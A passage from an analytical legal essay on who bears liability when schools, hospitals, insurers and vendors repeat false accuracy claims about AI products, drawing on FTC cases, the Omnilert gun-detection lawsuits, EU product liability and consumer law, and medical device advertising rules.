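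The policy covers only those three groups of products, and the comparison has limits. A false fibre label usually costs the buyer some money, while a false claim about a weapons scanner may lead a school to drop another safeguard. A similar system of guaranties would still be useful for AI. Vendors might publish fewer accuracy figures if they had to sign them and take responsibility when a customer repeated them unchanged.

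### Mouthguards and concussion

The FTC was much stricter with retailers that sold athletic mouthguards. In 2014 it warned five large retailers that their websites contained possibly deceptive claims about concussion protection. It urged them to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for all such claims, and told them that retailers as well as manufacturers could be liable for spreading false or unsubstantiated claims.

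Kelley Drye, a law firm that advises advertisers, objected in *FTC Asks (Too?) Much of Retailers* that the FTC had never explained what evidence would be enough. The FTC had brought only one case about mouthguards and concussion, which ended in a settlement that some dentists supported and others opposed in letters to the agency. The agency held that some mouthguards can reduce the impact to the lower jaw, but that no science directly linked them to a lower risk of concussion. The firm also thought the FTC was reading too much into *Porter & Dietsch*, which the agency cited in its letters to retailers, because the court had plainly been uneasy about treating a retailer just like an advertiser.

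The complaint about guidance is fair where experts disagree about the right test, but weaker where there is no evidence. If nobody has shown that mouthguards prevent concussion, a shop does not need a detailed standard to know that it should remove the claim. The same is true of a school that has never seen a test of its gun detection software.

The letters were warnings, and no court ruled on them. But they concerned claims that someone else had written about a safety product, often one for children, so they are a better guide than the FTC's policy on sweaters and furs to how the agency might view a deployer's safety claims.

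### Should an honest deployer answer?

A school district could accept the ruling against Pay'n Save but say it applies only to shops. Anyone who holds the district responsible for a false claim it honestly believed must defend three premises.

One premise is that whoever benefits from being believed should pay for the harm if the claim is false. Pay'n Save ran the advertisements to sell tablets. A school district will reply that it sells nothing and that its letter was meant to inform families. The district still gains from being believed, since a reassuring letter protects an expensive purchase from criticism and calms parents who might otherwise demand something else. But no shareholder profits from the letter, and any damages would come out of a budget for teaching children. Hospitals and private insurers cannot say they sell nothing, because they compete for patients and policyholders.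 The premise therefore supports a claim against a hospital more strongly than one against a school.

Another premise is that the speaker's honesty does not reduce the harm to the audience. The superintendent's sincerity does not make a parent who gave up her demand for metal detectors any safer. The district will object that the vendor deceived it too. The FTC treated schools as Evolv's victims, and it seems unfair to punish a victim for believing a lie. But the district can try to recover its losses under its contract with the vendor, while the parent has no contract with either of them. The vendor's deception is therefore a good reason for the district to sue the vendor, but a weaker reason for it to deny the parent any remedy. The district may recover little if the contract caps the vendor's liability or the vendor has gone out of business. Taxpayers, including the misled parents, would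 then cover the loss.

The remaining premise is that the district could have avoided making the false statement without unreasonable effort or expense. It could have left out the 99% detection rate and told parents that it had bought cameras designed to detect guns and that nobody had independently tested them. A district usually cannot test such a figure itself, because doing so takes many staged tests. That is a better excuse for buying the cameras than for repeating the figure, since an organisation can nearly always avoid vouching for a claim it cannot check.

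Good faith is a stronger excuse when the deployer cannot stay silent. A hospital may have to explain an AI tool to patients before they agree to its use, and the vendor's figures may be the only ones available. But the hospital does not need this excuse if it attributes the figures to the vendor and says it has not checked them.

These premises strongly support requiring an honest deployer to correct a false statement. A correction takes little effort, can be made without deciding who is to blame, and gives parents the information they lacked. The case for compensation is weaker unless the deployer was careless, and penalties seem fair only if it knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out.

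### Suing over a statement after someone is hurt

Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, so a harmed parent or pupil needs another legal basis. The most natural one for an honest but careless statement is negligent misrepresentation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, describes two versions of it.

The better-known version covers financial loss from false information that someone carelessly supplies, in the course of business or employment, to guide other people's business transactions. A supplier who lost money because of a hospital's false report might use it, but a parent deciding whether to trust a school's cameras is not engaged in a business transaction.

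The other version covers physical harm. Someone who carelessly gives false information may be liable if a person reasonably relies on it, acts, and is injured. The speaker can be careless in checking whether the information is accurate or in how he communicates it. He may also be liable to third parties he should expect the action to endanger. A superintendent who copied the 99% figure from a brochure was arguably careless about checking its accuracy.

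Reliance is harder to prove. The injured person has to show that somebody acted differently because of the statement. A pupil who was shot probably never read the letter to families, and a parent who read it may have worried less but done nothing differently. The best evidence would be a record of a decision, such as a board minute recording that members had rejected metal detectors because the new cameras were so accurate.

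The injured person need not be the one who relied on a misleading statement. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), the California Supreme Court allowed a student to sue school districts whose officials had written glowing references for a former employee that left out accusations of sexual misconduct. Another district hired him, and the student said that he then molested her. She had not read the references, but the court accepted that the people who hired him had relied on them. By the same reasoning, a pupil might sue over a report that misled a school board. But the student alleged that the officials knew about the accusations, so her case does not show that an honest mistake would be enough. Courts in other states may also decline to follow the decision.

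The injured pupil must also prove causation, by showing that the harm would probably not have happened if the district had told the truth. Even if the board would have bought metal detectors, the pupil must show that they would probably have been running at the right door that morning and that staff would have stopped the gun. Under the *Restatement*, the shooter's crime does not excuse the district if the risk of such a crime is what made the district's conduct negligent, though the jury may still blame the shooter.

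A public institution may also be immune from some lawsuits. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for many kinds of negligence, excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a man who had bought a house after a careless federal appraisal lost because of this exclusion. Tennessee's law on suing local governments has a similar exclusion for an employee's negligent or intentional misrepresentation. Maryland, by contrast, does not let a county school board claim sovereign immunity against claims of $400,000 or less.

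Private hospitals and insurers generally lack this immunity, so a private hospital could owe a large sum for a false sentence about an AI product that would cost a public school in Tennessee nothing. Immunity has a reasonable purpose, since officials who feared a lawsuit over every sentence might tell the public very little. But it also covers statements that officials could easily have left out.

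### Kenwood High School: a false alarm

Two pending lawsuits involving Omnilert arose from what its gun detection software did or failed to do. On 20 October 2025, police handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, over a bag of Doritos while he was with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Omnilert's staff had reviewed the software's alert and passed it on at 7:04 p.m.

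School safety staff and a police representative saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert by 7:06. The principal had not noticed the cancellation, and at 7:17 she reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. According to the complaint, as recounted in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

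The four sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, lists the defendants on its *Omnilert* page as Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials. The students say that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures to prevent an armed response to a false alert, and that Omnilert provided its service negligently. They want damages and an order keeping the product out of the county's schools until staff have better procedures and training.

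None of these claims depends on what the district told families about the software. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes the complaint's accusation that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols", which concerns how they used the product. The students also dispute Omnilert's claims of reliability, but a jury could find for them without deciding whether anyone had advertised the software falsely.

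The complaint also alleges that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives, citing a November 2025 report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the inspector general's findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police.

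At those rates, if the software flagged 10,000 objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would lead to a call to the police. Some of the alerts that reached the district without leading to a call showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and sending such images to a person is part of the system's job. A call to the police does not mean that there was a gun. The figures also don't measure how many guns the software missed, because a missed gun produces no alert.

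They do show that an alert alone was very weak evidence of an emergency. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a firearm at Kenwood at 90%. Taken at face value, that means nine in ten alerts with the same score should involve a gun. Nobody has published results for high-scoring alerts alone, so the 90% does not strictly contradict the "fewer than 1%". But a principal who sees "90%" on a screen and has never heard of the "fewer than 1%" will probably react too strongly. Exaggerated capability claims can mislead staff as well as the public, and make them act on a bad alert.

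The district made most of its public statements after the event. The Baltimore Banner reported that district officials said at the time that Omnilert was working as intended. The company also said the system had operated as designed, meaning that the software had detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. A parent could easily take "working as intended" to mean that the software was accurate.

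When the inspector general's report came out, WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reproduced a statement from the district saying that the report "affirms the information we provided". In part it did, since the investigators found no racial bias and concluded that the boy's hand movement, including its position and angle, had triggered the alert. But they also found that zooming in on the image on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. They could not confirm that the district had trained its principals in person before switching the system on, because the district supplied no attendance logs. The district accepted the report's recommendations and retrained its administrators.

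### Antioch High School: a missed gun

The software failed in the opposite way at Antioch High School in Nashville, where it raised no alert before the fatal shooting in January 2025. Antonyous Henin, the student wounded in the shooting, sued in Davidson County in May 2026.

Luis A. (2026), in *Un superviviente de un tiroteo escolar demanda a la empresa*, reports that a school shooting survivor sued Omnilert and System Integrations, which resold and installed Omnilert's product. He did not sue the school district, which had approved a contract worth more than $1 million in 2023. The complaint says that Omnilert knew or should have known that its software could fail because of a camera's position, its distance from the gun, the angle, the lighting, or how much of the weapon was visible. "Knew or should have known" covers both a knowledge standard and a reasonable care standard.

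Henin's case relies much more on statements than the Kenwood suit does, but those statements came from the vendor, Omnilert. His lawyers cite promises on its website, using copies the Internet Archive saved a few days before the shooting. None of the reported claims rests on anything the district said.

The district's spokesman, Sean Braisted, explained the failure at a press conference afterwards, saying that the attacker's position relative to the cameras meant the image was not close enough for an accurate reading. Omnilert can argue that the software was sound and the cameras were in the wrong place for this attack, while Henin can argue that the company failed to disclose that the software needed a close image.

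If Nashville's officials had repeated Omnilert's promise of detection "before a shot is fired", a family suing over it would have had to prove that someone relied on the statement and that a truthful one would have prevented the injury. Even then, Tennessee's exclusion for misrepresentation might have ended the case. The vendor is easier to sue because it wrote the promise and has no such immunity. The district may still have been at fault, but the court will not decide whether it was.

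In both cases the plaintiffs had an obvious event to sue over. A false claim that leads to no alarm or shooting may mislead thousands of parents without giving any of them a practical reason to sue. If the law leaves such claims to private lawsuits, courts will mostly hear the ones that happen to precede a disaster.

### The new European directive

European law will soon make it easier to get compensation for some of these injuries. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including AI, applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person need not have bought the product, so a pupil or patient could claim.

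A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the product was presented and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. A manufacturer that advertises that its gun detector will spot a gun before the first shot has encouraged people to expect that, and a detector that misses a gun has failed at its main purpose. A single miss would not automatically prove a defect, since nobody can reasonably expect a camera to see a gun under a coat.

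The directive also helps injured people get evidence. If they have a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A family would no longer depend on the vendor's goodwill to learn how it arrived at the 99% figure.

Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not fright alone. Taki Allen is now in therapy, according to his grandfather, so a European court in a similar case would ask whether doctors recognised his condition.

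The directive is much less useful against a deployer. A school that buys a detector and uses it under the vendor's name is not a manufacturer. It can become one if it presents itself as the maker by putting its own name or trademark on the product, or if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control. A hospital that renamed a vendor's triage software after itself would seriously risk being treated as the manufacturer, and its good faith would be no defence.

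A false statement is not a defective product either. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not liable for a defective product under the earlier directive, because the advice was a service unrelated to the printed paper itself. The new directive also excludes information from its definition of a product. A false claim in a superintendent's letter about the cameras would likewise not count as a defective product.

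People misled by a deployer must therefore rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, including against some users of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

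## Which deployers consumer law reaches

A misled parent or patient can use consumer law only if it applies to the deployer. Suppose a vendor sells the same AI eye test to a pharmacy chain and a public school district, and both tell families, "Our AI eye test detects short sight with 99% accuracy." Neither has checked the figure, which is false. In the United States, the FTC could order the pharmacy chain to stop making the claim, as it did with Pay'n Save, but the FTC probably has no power over the school district.

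### Companies and nonprofit hospitals

The FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission act against "persons, partnerships, or corporations". This clearly covers pharmacy chains, for-profit hospitals and companies that run private schools. But the Act defines a corporation more narrowly than everyday speech. A company or association counts if it was set up to do business "for its own profit or that of its members", according to the official text on GovInfo, the US government's document service.

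More than half of American community hospitals are nonprofit. They can earn more than they spend, but the surplus has to go into their charitable work. In 1969 a federal appeals court held in *Community Blood Bank of Kansas City Area Inc v. FTC* that "corporation" in the FTC Act does not cover every nonprofit, and that the FTC had no power over organisations that pursue only charitable purposes and make no profit for themselves or their members. But an organisation could not escape the agency just by registering as a nonprofit.

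*California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999) concerned a nonprofit association of dentists that restricted its members' advertising. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a nonprofit that "provides substantial economic benefit to its for-profit members". By that reasoning, the FTC could pursue an association of privately run eye clinics that promoted the AI test to attract customers for its members.

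An ordinary nonprofit hospital has no members who profit in this way. If it and a for-profit hospital posted the same false accuracy figure, both would mislead patients equally, but of the two hospitals, the FTC could act only against the for-profit one. The agency could still pursue the vendor that supplied the figure.

### States and public schools

The leading case on whether consumer law reaches states concerns an FTC rule on optometry. In the mid-1970s the FTC began investigating state laws that kept optometrists from working for companies, practising in shopping centres or using trade names. It concluded that these laws raised prices and reduced the quality of eye care, and in 1989 it issued a rule declaring many of them unfair. The rule applied to "any state or local governmental entity".

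Several states challenged the FTC's rule against certain state restrictions on optometrists, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *California State Board of Optometry v. Federal Trade Commission* (1990). The court reasoned that the word "person" in a statute ordinarily excludes the state. Congress must make its intent unmistakably clear if it wants to change the balance of power between the federal government and the states, and the court found no sign of that intent in the FTC Act's wording or history.

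The decision protects a state "acting in its sovereign capacity". Licensing optometrists is plainly a sovereign act, but a superintendent's letter about an eye test is not a law. The court noted that antitrust law can apply to public bodies when they act more like businesses, and later agreed that antitrust cases denying protection to some state and local bodies apply equally to FTC rules. The law firm Nossaman's *This Isn't North Carolina, Toto* describes a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that the FTC could order a state body, North Carolina's dental board, to stop sending warning letters to teeth whiteners who were not dentists.

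These disputes were about competition, and none involved a public body that had misled the people it served. The FTC's argument would be strongest if a school district charged for the eye test and advertised it to the whole town. A district that gives the test free during the school day is performing a public duty and selling nothing.

### Insurers

Congress largely left insurance regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, so the FTC Act applies to the business of insurance only to the extent that state law does not regulate it. In *FTC v. National Casualty Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not regulate insurers' advertising in states that had their own laws against deceptive insurance advertising. But in *FTC v. Travelers Health Association* (1960), it held that an insurer's home state could not block the FTC from acting by claiming to regulate what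 the insurer mailed to people in other states.

States generally have unfair trade practices laws for insurers, often based on a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators. The model law forbids untrue, deceptive or misleading public statements about the business of insurance or how an insurer conducts it. If an insurer falsely told policyholders "our AI assesses claims with 98% accuracy", the statement would fit that description. This rule is separate from any duty to supervise the AI models an insurer buys.

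Many states do not let individuals sue under these laws, so a misled policyholder may still have to rely on the state insurance commissioner. General consumer statutes do not always offer another way to sue. In a state-by-state review of those statutes, the National Consumer Law Center (2022) criticised one because a court could read its wording as entirely exempting insurers and utility companies.

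### State consumer statutes

State consumer laws can reach some deployers that the FTC cannot, and many let misled people sue. But these laws often apply only to a "person" engaged in "trade or commerce", and public bodies may also claim immunity.

*Meyer v. Community College of Beaver County*, a 2014 Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision, shows how hard it can be to sue a public body. Former students had paid for a police training programme at a public college. In 2002 state officials withdrew the programme's certification, allegedly because of the college's misconduct, leaving the students with courses of little value. The students sued under a statute that allows up to triple damages and defines a "person" to include corporations, partnerships and "any other legal entities".

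A lower court ruled for the students. It reasoned that consumers should have a remedy when a local agency deceives them, and that if an agency was not a "person", it also could not sue under the statute when someone deceived it.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court called it a close question but sided with the college. The legislature had passed the law in 1968 to protect buyers from exploitative merchants, at a time when governments had broad immunity. The penalties also seemed wrong for a public body. A court can dissolve an offender that defies an injunction, and the judges doubted that the legislature had meant to let the attorney general abolish local governments this way. The students could still pursue their contract and warranty claims.

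Upper Darby is in Pennsylvania, so parents there could not use this statute against the school district over its letter about Evolv's scanners. Even against a private school, parents could sue under it only if they had bought or leased goods or services and lost money or property, and a parent who feels falsely reassured may have lost neither.

Chief Justice Castille added that the college was not engaged in trade or commerce. He quoted a lower-court judge who compared it to state parks, which rent out campsites as private campgrounds do without becoming businesses. The comparison is reasonable for a park's basic purpose but less so for its advertising, because a camper who pays for a site based on a false description is in the same position whether the campground is public or private.

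Massachusetts has a similar definition of "person", but its courts have looked more closely at what the institution was doing. In *Boston Housing Authority v. Howard*, the court accepted that a public body might be in trade when it bought electricity or dealt with insurers for its hospital's patients, but not when it carried out its statutory duty to help the public. A school district might therefore be in trade when it negotiates with Evolv but not when it writes to parents.

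Private nonprofits can fall outside consumer law by the same reasoning. *Massachusetts Court Clarifies Chapter 93A Applicability To Nonprofits And Educational Institutions* (Thomas, 2025) describes a federal case in which a language school accused a nonprofit seminary of fraudulently luring away 91 of its students. The court dismissed the claim under the state's consumer law because enrolling students was part of the seminary's core educational mission. By contrast, the law had applied to Boston University when it hired another organisation to provide revenue-raising services outside its mission.

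A charity's advertising can be exempt from consumer law too. In *Booth v. Gutterman* (2012), a Massachusetts Superior Court judge refused to let plaintiffs add a claim about a charitable hospital's advertisements for its emergency services. He considered the hospital's advertising "only incidental to its core function of providing medical care". Other judges may not follow the ruling, which is brief and concerned a part of the statute meant for disputes between businesses. It is also hard to defend, because a hospital advertises to attract patients. If other judges adopted the reasoning, a nonprofit hospital that exaggerated its AI's accuracy could be outside both the FTC Act and the state's consumer law.

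Even a public body that is clearly doing business may be immune from consumer claims. Dohoney's *The beginning of the end of Chapter 93A claims against Massachusetts* (2012) discusses a dispute over the University of Massachusetts's licensing of inventions. The university had signed the contracts "solely for profit", but a federal judge held that the legislature had never clearly given up the state's immunity from consumer claims. In Florida, a 2015 ruling about the state lottery similarly barred claims for deceptive practices and misleading advertising, though people could still sue the state for breach of contract. In *Sun 'N Lake of Sebring Improvement Dist. v. Ayala* (2018), a local improvement district lost its appeal in the Florida District Court of Appeal partly because nobody had told the court about the lottery ruling. The judges noted the ruling themselves but decided the case without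 it.

A school district that has no immunity can also win because the statute doesn't cover it. The Great Falls school district in Montana agreed to give Coke and Pepsi the exclusive right to sell soft drinks in its buildings for ten years in return for $500,000, and a displaced vending company sued. In *Montana Vending, Inc. v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co* (2003), the Montana Supreme Court held that the district had no immunity for the deal but was not a "person" engaged in "business" under the state's competition rules. The court did not decide whether the separate consumer protection part of the same law covers school districts.

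### A German health fund's website

Whether European consumer law applies depends much more on who was misled than on who owns the institution. The leading case concerns BKK Mobil Oil, a health insurance fund that is a public body within Germany's statutory insurance system.

In December 2008 BKK, a German public health insurance fund, warned members on its website that if they left, they would have to stay with their new fund for 18 months. They might also have to pay more if the new fund demanded an extra contribution. BKK did not mention that German law gave them a special right to cancel in that case. The Wettbewerbszentrale, an association that combats unfair competition, told BKK to stop. BKK removed the text and admitted that the text was wrong, but refused to sign an undertaking with a penalty for repeating the warning. It argued that the rules on misleading commercial practices did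 not apply to a public body that sought no profit.

Two German courts ruled against BKK. On a further appeal, Germany's Federal Court of Justice also considered the statement misleading, but it asked the EU's highest court whether BKK was a "trader" under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

In *BKK v Wettbewerbszentrale* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that BKK, a German public health insurer, was a trader under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The court reasoned that BKK's status under German law did not matter because the directive must have the same meaning in every member state. The directive defines a trader as "any natural or legal person" acting for business purposes and does not exclude public bodies or those with a public task. It also treats traders as the opposite of consumers, and BKK's members were plainly consumers. False information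 could lead them to make a choice they would not otherwise have made, so it did not matter whether the body that misled them was public or private.

The blog post *BKK Mobil Oil* (2013) criticised the judges for not explaining how to tell a public practice from a commercial one. The criticism is fair, since calling a trader the opposite of a consumer does not help identify either.

The directive covers only conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, and a misleading statement must be likely to affect a decision about a transaction. BKK's members were deciding whether to move to a competing fund. If a public fund tried to keep its members by exaggerating how well its AI detects cancer, the case would look much like BKK's. A letter about cameras at a free state school would be different, because the parents are probably not deciding whether to buy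 anything.

Other rulings show how payment can bring education within consumer law. Courthouse News reported that in 2018 the Court of Justice held that a Belgian college could be a "seller or supplier" under the EU's rules on unfair contract terms, even though it was mostly publicly funded. The dispute was over interest and charges on a student's debt. Lewis Silkin's *CJEU considers if parents are consumers when buying private educational services* (2025) describes a later case, in which a Bulgarian private school demanded a contractual penalty from a mother who moved her children before the end of the year. The court held that she was a consumer even though the law required her to educate her children, because she could choose between a state school and a private one. The children were not consumers under those rules because they had not signed a contract.

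### The United Kingdom

The UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* defines "business" to include "the activities of any government department or local or public authority". The Act's rules against misleading consumers apply to conduct from 6 April 2025.

The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the rules, describes their reach more cautiously. In its guidance *Unfair commercial practices*, updated in November 2025, it treats public bodies as traders when they engage in commercial transactions with consumers, such as charging for a passport. As in the EU, many kinds of misleading statement are unlawful only if they are likely to affect a consumer's decision about a product. Even small decisions count, such as whether to visit a shop or click through on a website.

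Consumer law would therefore almost certainly cover a public hospital that advertised AI-assisted scans to paying patients. The case for covering a state school's letter about its cameras is much weaker. A parent could argue that the school supplies education and that the letter affects whether she keeps her child there, but that argument goes well beyond the Authority's examples.

The guidance is clearer about vendors. In one example, a wholesaler tells clothes shops how much recycled material its products contain. The claim must be accurate even though the wholesaler never sells to consumers, because the shops will sell the products to them. An AI vendor that gave a private clinic a false accuracy figure to use with patients would be in much the same position.

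### Rules for governments' own statements

Governments have some accuracy rules of their own. In the United States, the Information Quality Act of 2000 requires federal agencies to maintain the quality and objectivity of the information they publish, and to let affected people ask for corrections. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies, issued detailed guidelines in 2002.

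Under those guidelines, an agency is responsible for an outside party's information if it publishes the information in a way that reasonably suggests agreement. This is close to the Australian test for adopting a claim. If a federal health agency wrote on its website that a company's software detects sepsis with 86% accuracy, it would have to be able to defend the number. It would not be responsible if it only linked to the company's site, or if it clearly presented an opinion as someone else's.

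The guidelines also exclude press releases and letters to individuals, two of the most common ways for a vendor's claim to reach the public. The exclusion would cover the FTC's press release about Workado, which gave a detection rate as an accuracy rate. A person whose request for correction fails may have no other remedy, because a federal appeals court held in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. The Act also does not cover school districts or state agencies.

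Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics requires producers of official statistics to use sound methods and explain the limits of their figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation can publicly criticise a minister who misuses a number, but it cannot fine anyone. A vendor's accuracy rate is not an official statistic, so the vendor need not follow the code when producing it. But when a minister quotes such a figure, the regulator can press the department to publish the source so others can check it.

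Ministers must also follow a code of conduct, but it proved a poor way to test claims about AI in the case of Babylon, a company that offered NHS patients video appointments with doctors and had an AI symptom checker. In June 2018 Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for British general practitioners, against an average pass mark of 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which runs the exam, rejected the comparison. In November, researchers wrote in *The Lancet* that Babylon had not shown convincingly that its system would do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse.

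Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, was a patient of Babylon's video service and an enthusiastic supporter. That November a newspaper published his praise for the company in a Babylon-sponsored supplement. The opposition Labour Party accused him of breaking the ministerial code, but he stayed in office. The complaint was about his support for a private company, so nobody had to establish whether the AI worked as well as Babylon claimed.

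Until November 2024, the prime minister decided whether to order an investigation into a minister. The independent adviser on ministerial standards can now start one without the prime minister's permission, but the prime minister still decides whether to punish the minister. A patient who relied on a minister's praise for an AI product has no claim under the Ministerial Code.

### Voters or courts

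People who oppose applying consumer law to public bodies argue that other controls suit those bodies better. In the Pennsylvania college case, Judge Leavitt of the lower court pointed to open-records laws, constitutional guarantees of due process and civil rights lawsuits. A colleague, Judge Brobson, objected that damages would put private claimants' interests ahead of the public's. Voters can also replace an elected school board if they think it misled them.

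Voters can punish a false claim only if they discover that it is false. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, the district did not tell parents about a Glock that its scanners had missed. A reporter revealed it using almost 2,000 emails obtained under open-records laws, but only after the district had bought the scanners. Even well-informed voters must judge a school board on its teaching, taxes and buildings all at once, so a misleading claim about scanners may have little effect on the election. Pupils and many immigrant parents cannot vote at all.

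Many pupils have only one affordable school, and a patient in an ambulance seldom chooses the hospital. These pupils and patients arguably need more protection from false claims than the customers of a pharmacy chain, who can use another chain if they stop trusting it.

Existing consumer law is badly designed to provide it, because it mostly protects people's choices as buyers. BKK's statement was unlawful because it could stop members from switching funds. If members had been unable to switch, the statement would have been just as false, but the case against BKK would have been weaker. Declaring every school and hospital a trader would therefore not help many parents and patients. A legislature would also have to cover false statements that affect whether people accept a service, object to it or ask for a safeguard.

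Most objections to applying consumer law to public bodies concern its penalties. The Pennsylvania judges worried about triple damages and the dissolution of local governments. In the German case, by contrast, the Wettbewerbszentrale wanted BKK to stop publishing one misleading passage, and the first court to hear the case ordered BKK to do so and to pay €208.65 plus interest.

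## Medical device marketing and hospital advertising

BKK had to stop repeating one misleading warning. A company that makes the wrong claim about a medical device can lose the right to sell it, because regulators use the company's claims to decide what the device is for and whether anyone has reviewed it for that purpose. The rules are much looser for hospitals describing the same devices to patients.

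### Intended use and misbranding

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most AI devices onto the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017) explains that the FDA usually takes a new device's intended use from the manufacturer's application, especially the draft labelling. Once the device is on sale, the agency can consider far more evidence of its intended use.

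eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling". The FDA can infer that intent from advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design, or how the company distributes it. The law firm Sidley, in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021), points out that the agency can now find that a product is intended for medical use even if the manufacturer never made a medical claim. But a manufacturer's knowledge that doctors have found a new use for its product is not enough by itself to show that it intends that use.

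Suppose the FDA has cleared software that helps radiologists find suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the manufacturer advertises that it also predicts who will develop cancer within five years. The FDA can treat the prediction as a new intended use that it has not reviewed. The device is then "misbranded", because it lacks adequate directions for that use or because the manufacturer did not notify the agency. Selling a misbranded device is illegal, and the basic offence does not require intent to mislead.

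A device is also misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading. The FDA considers what the words and pictures imply as well as what they state, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *FDA Regulation of Medical Device Advertising and Promotion*. Under the law, labelling can also be misleading because it omits important facts, such as the consequences of using the device.

The FDA regulates device labelling, which includes brochures that accompany a device, and the advertising of "restricted" devices, whose sale or use it has specially limited. The FTC is mainly responsible for the advertising of other devices, which probably include most AI software. But even when the FTC judges whether an advertisement is true, the FDA can use that advertisement as evidence of a new intended use.

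The intended-use rule does little to stop inflated accuracy figures. If the manufacturer of the mammogram software falsely advertises 99% accuracy, it exaggerates how well the software works but does not change its intended use. The FDA must then either show that the figure appeared in misleading labelling or leave the claim to the FTC. The FDA sent more than 200 letters challenging promotional claims in 2025, but Chen (2026) notes in *FDA Medical Device Advertising and Promotion Compliance Guide* that most of its enforcement has concerned drugs.

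### The same sentence on a hospital's website

Suppose a hospital buys the mammogram software and tells patients on its website that the software predicts cancer five years ahead. The hospital did not write the labelling, so its statement is not evidence of what the manufacturer intended, unless the manufacturer supplied or encouraged it. The FDA could act against the manufacturer for printing the same claim in a brochure, but it would have much more trouble acting against the hospital for posting it.

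The intended-use rule also applies beyond manufacturers, requiring a "packer, distributor, or seller" who intends a device for a new use to supply labelling for that use. A hospital that charged patients for the AI's prediction might look like a seller. It would argue that it sells a reading of a scan, not the software, and that the FDA generally does not regulate the practice of medicine.

That restraint makes sense when a doctor decides to use a device in an unusual way for one patient, whose history she knows and whose questions she can answer, but less sense for a web page that thousands of people read before they see a doctor.

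Hospitals answer mainly to general advertising law. The strict FTC rule under which the drugstore chain Pay'n Save was held liable applies to device advertisements no matter who runs them, but the FTC has no authority over an ordinary nonprofit hospital.

### Article 7 of the European regulation

The European Union's medical device regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, deals with claims more directly. Arnold & Porter's *Advertising of Medical Devices* (2022) describes its Article 7 as new, and as covering both promotional and non-promotional activity. The article prohibits misleading users or patients about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance. It lists four ways of doing so:

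- claiming functions or properties that the device does not have
- creating a false impression about treatment or diagnosis
- failing to tell the user or patient about a likely risk of using the device as intended
- suggesting uses beyond those for which the device was assessed

An inflated accuracy figure is plainly a claim about performance, so the rule covers it without any need to consider intended use. A manufacturer, or anyone else the article covers, can also break the rule by leaving out a risk.

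Under Article 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), "it shall be prohibited" to mislead in labelling, instructions, advertising and so on. Other articles assign duties to manufacturers, importers and distributors, but Article 7 does not specify who must comply. Read literally, it applies to a hospital that advertises a device. The hospital's best argument would be that it was advertising its own breast screening service. That would be persuasive for a page about "modern scanning" but much less so for one that named the software and gave its detection rate.

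National authorities enforce the rule, and some countries add their own. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Advertising for medical devices* does not distinguish between advertising to the public and advertising to health professionals. The Johner Institute's *Medical device advertising in Germany and the EU* says that Germany's law on health advertising also covers devices, and that German courts regularly expect scientific evidence for medical claims.

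### Surgical robots on hospital websites

The best measurements of how hospitals repeat manufacturers' claims come from studies of surgical robots. A surgeon sits at a console and controls the robot's instruments, which enter the patient through small cuts. During the period studied, Intuitive Surgical made nearly all the surgical robots in American hospitals, so researchers could recognise the manufacturer's material fairly easily.

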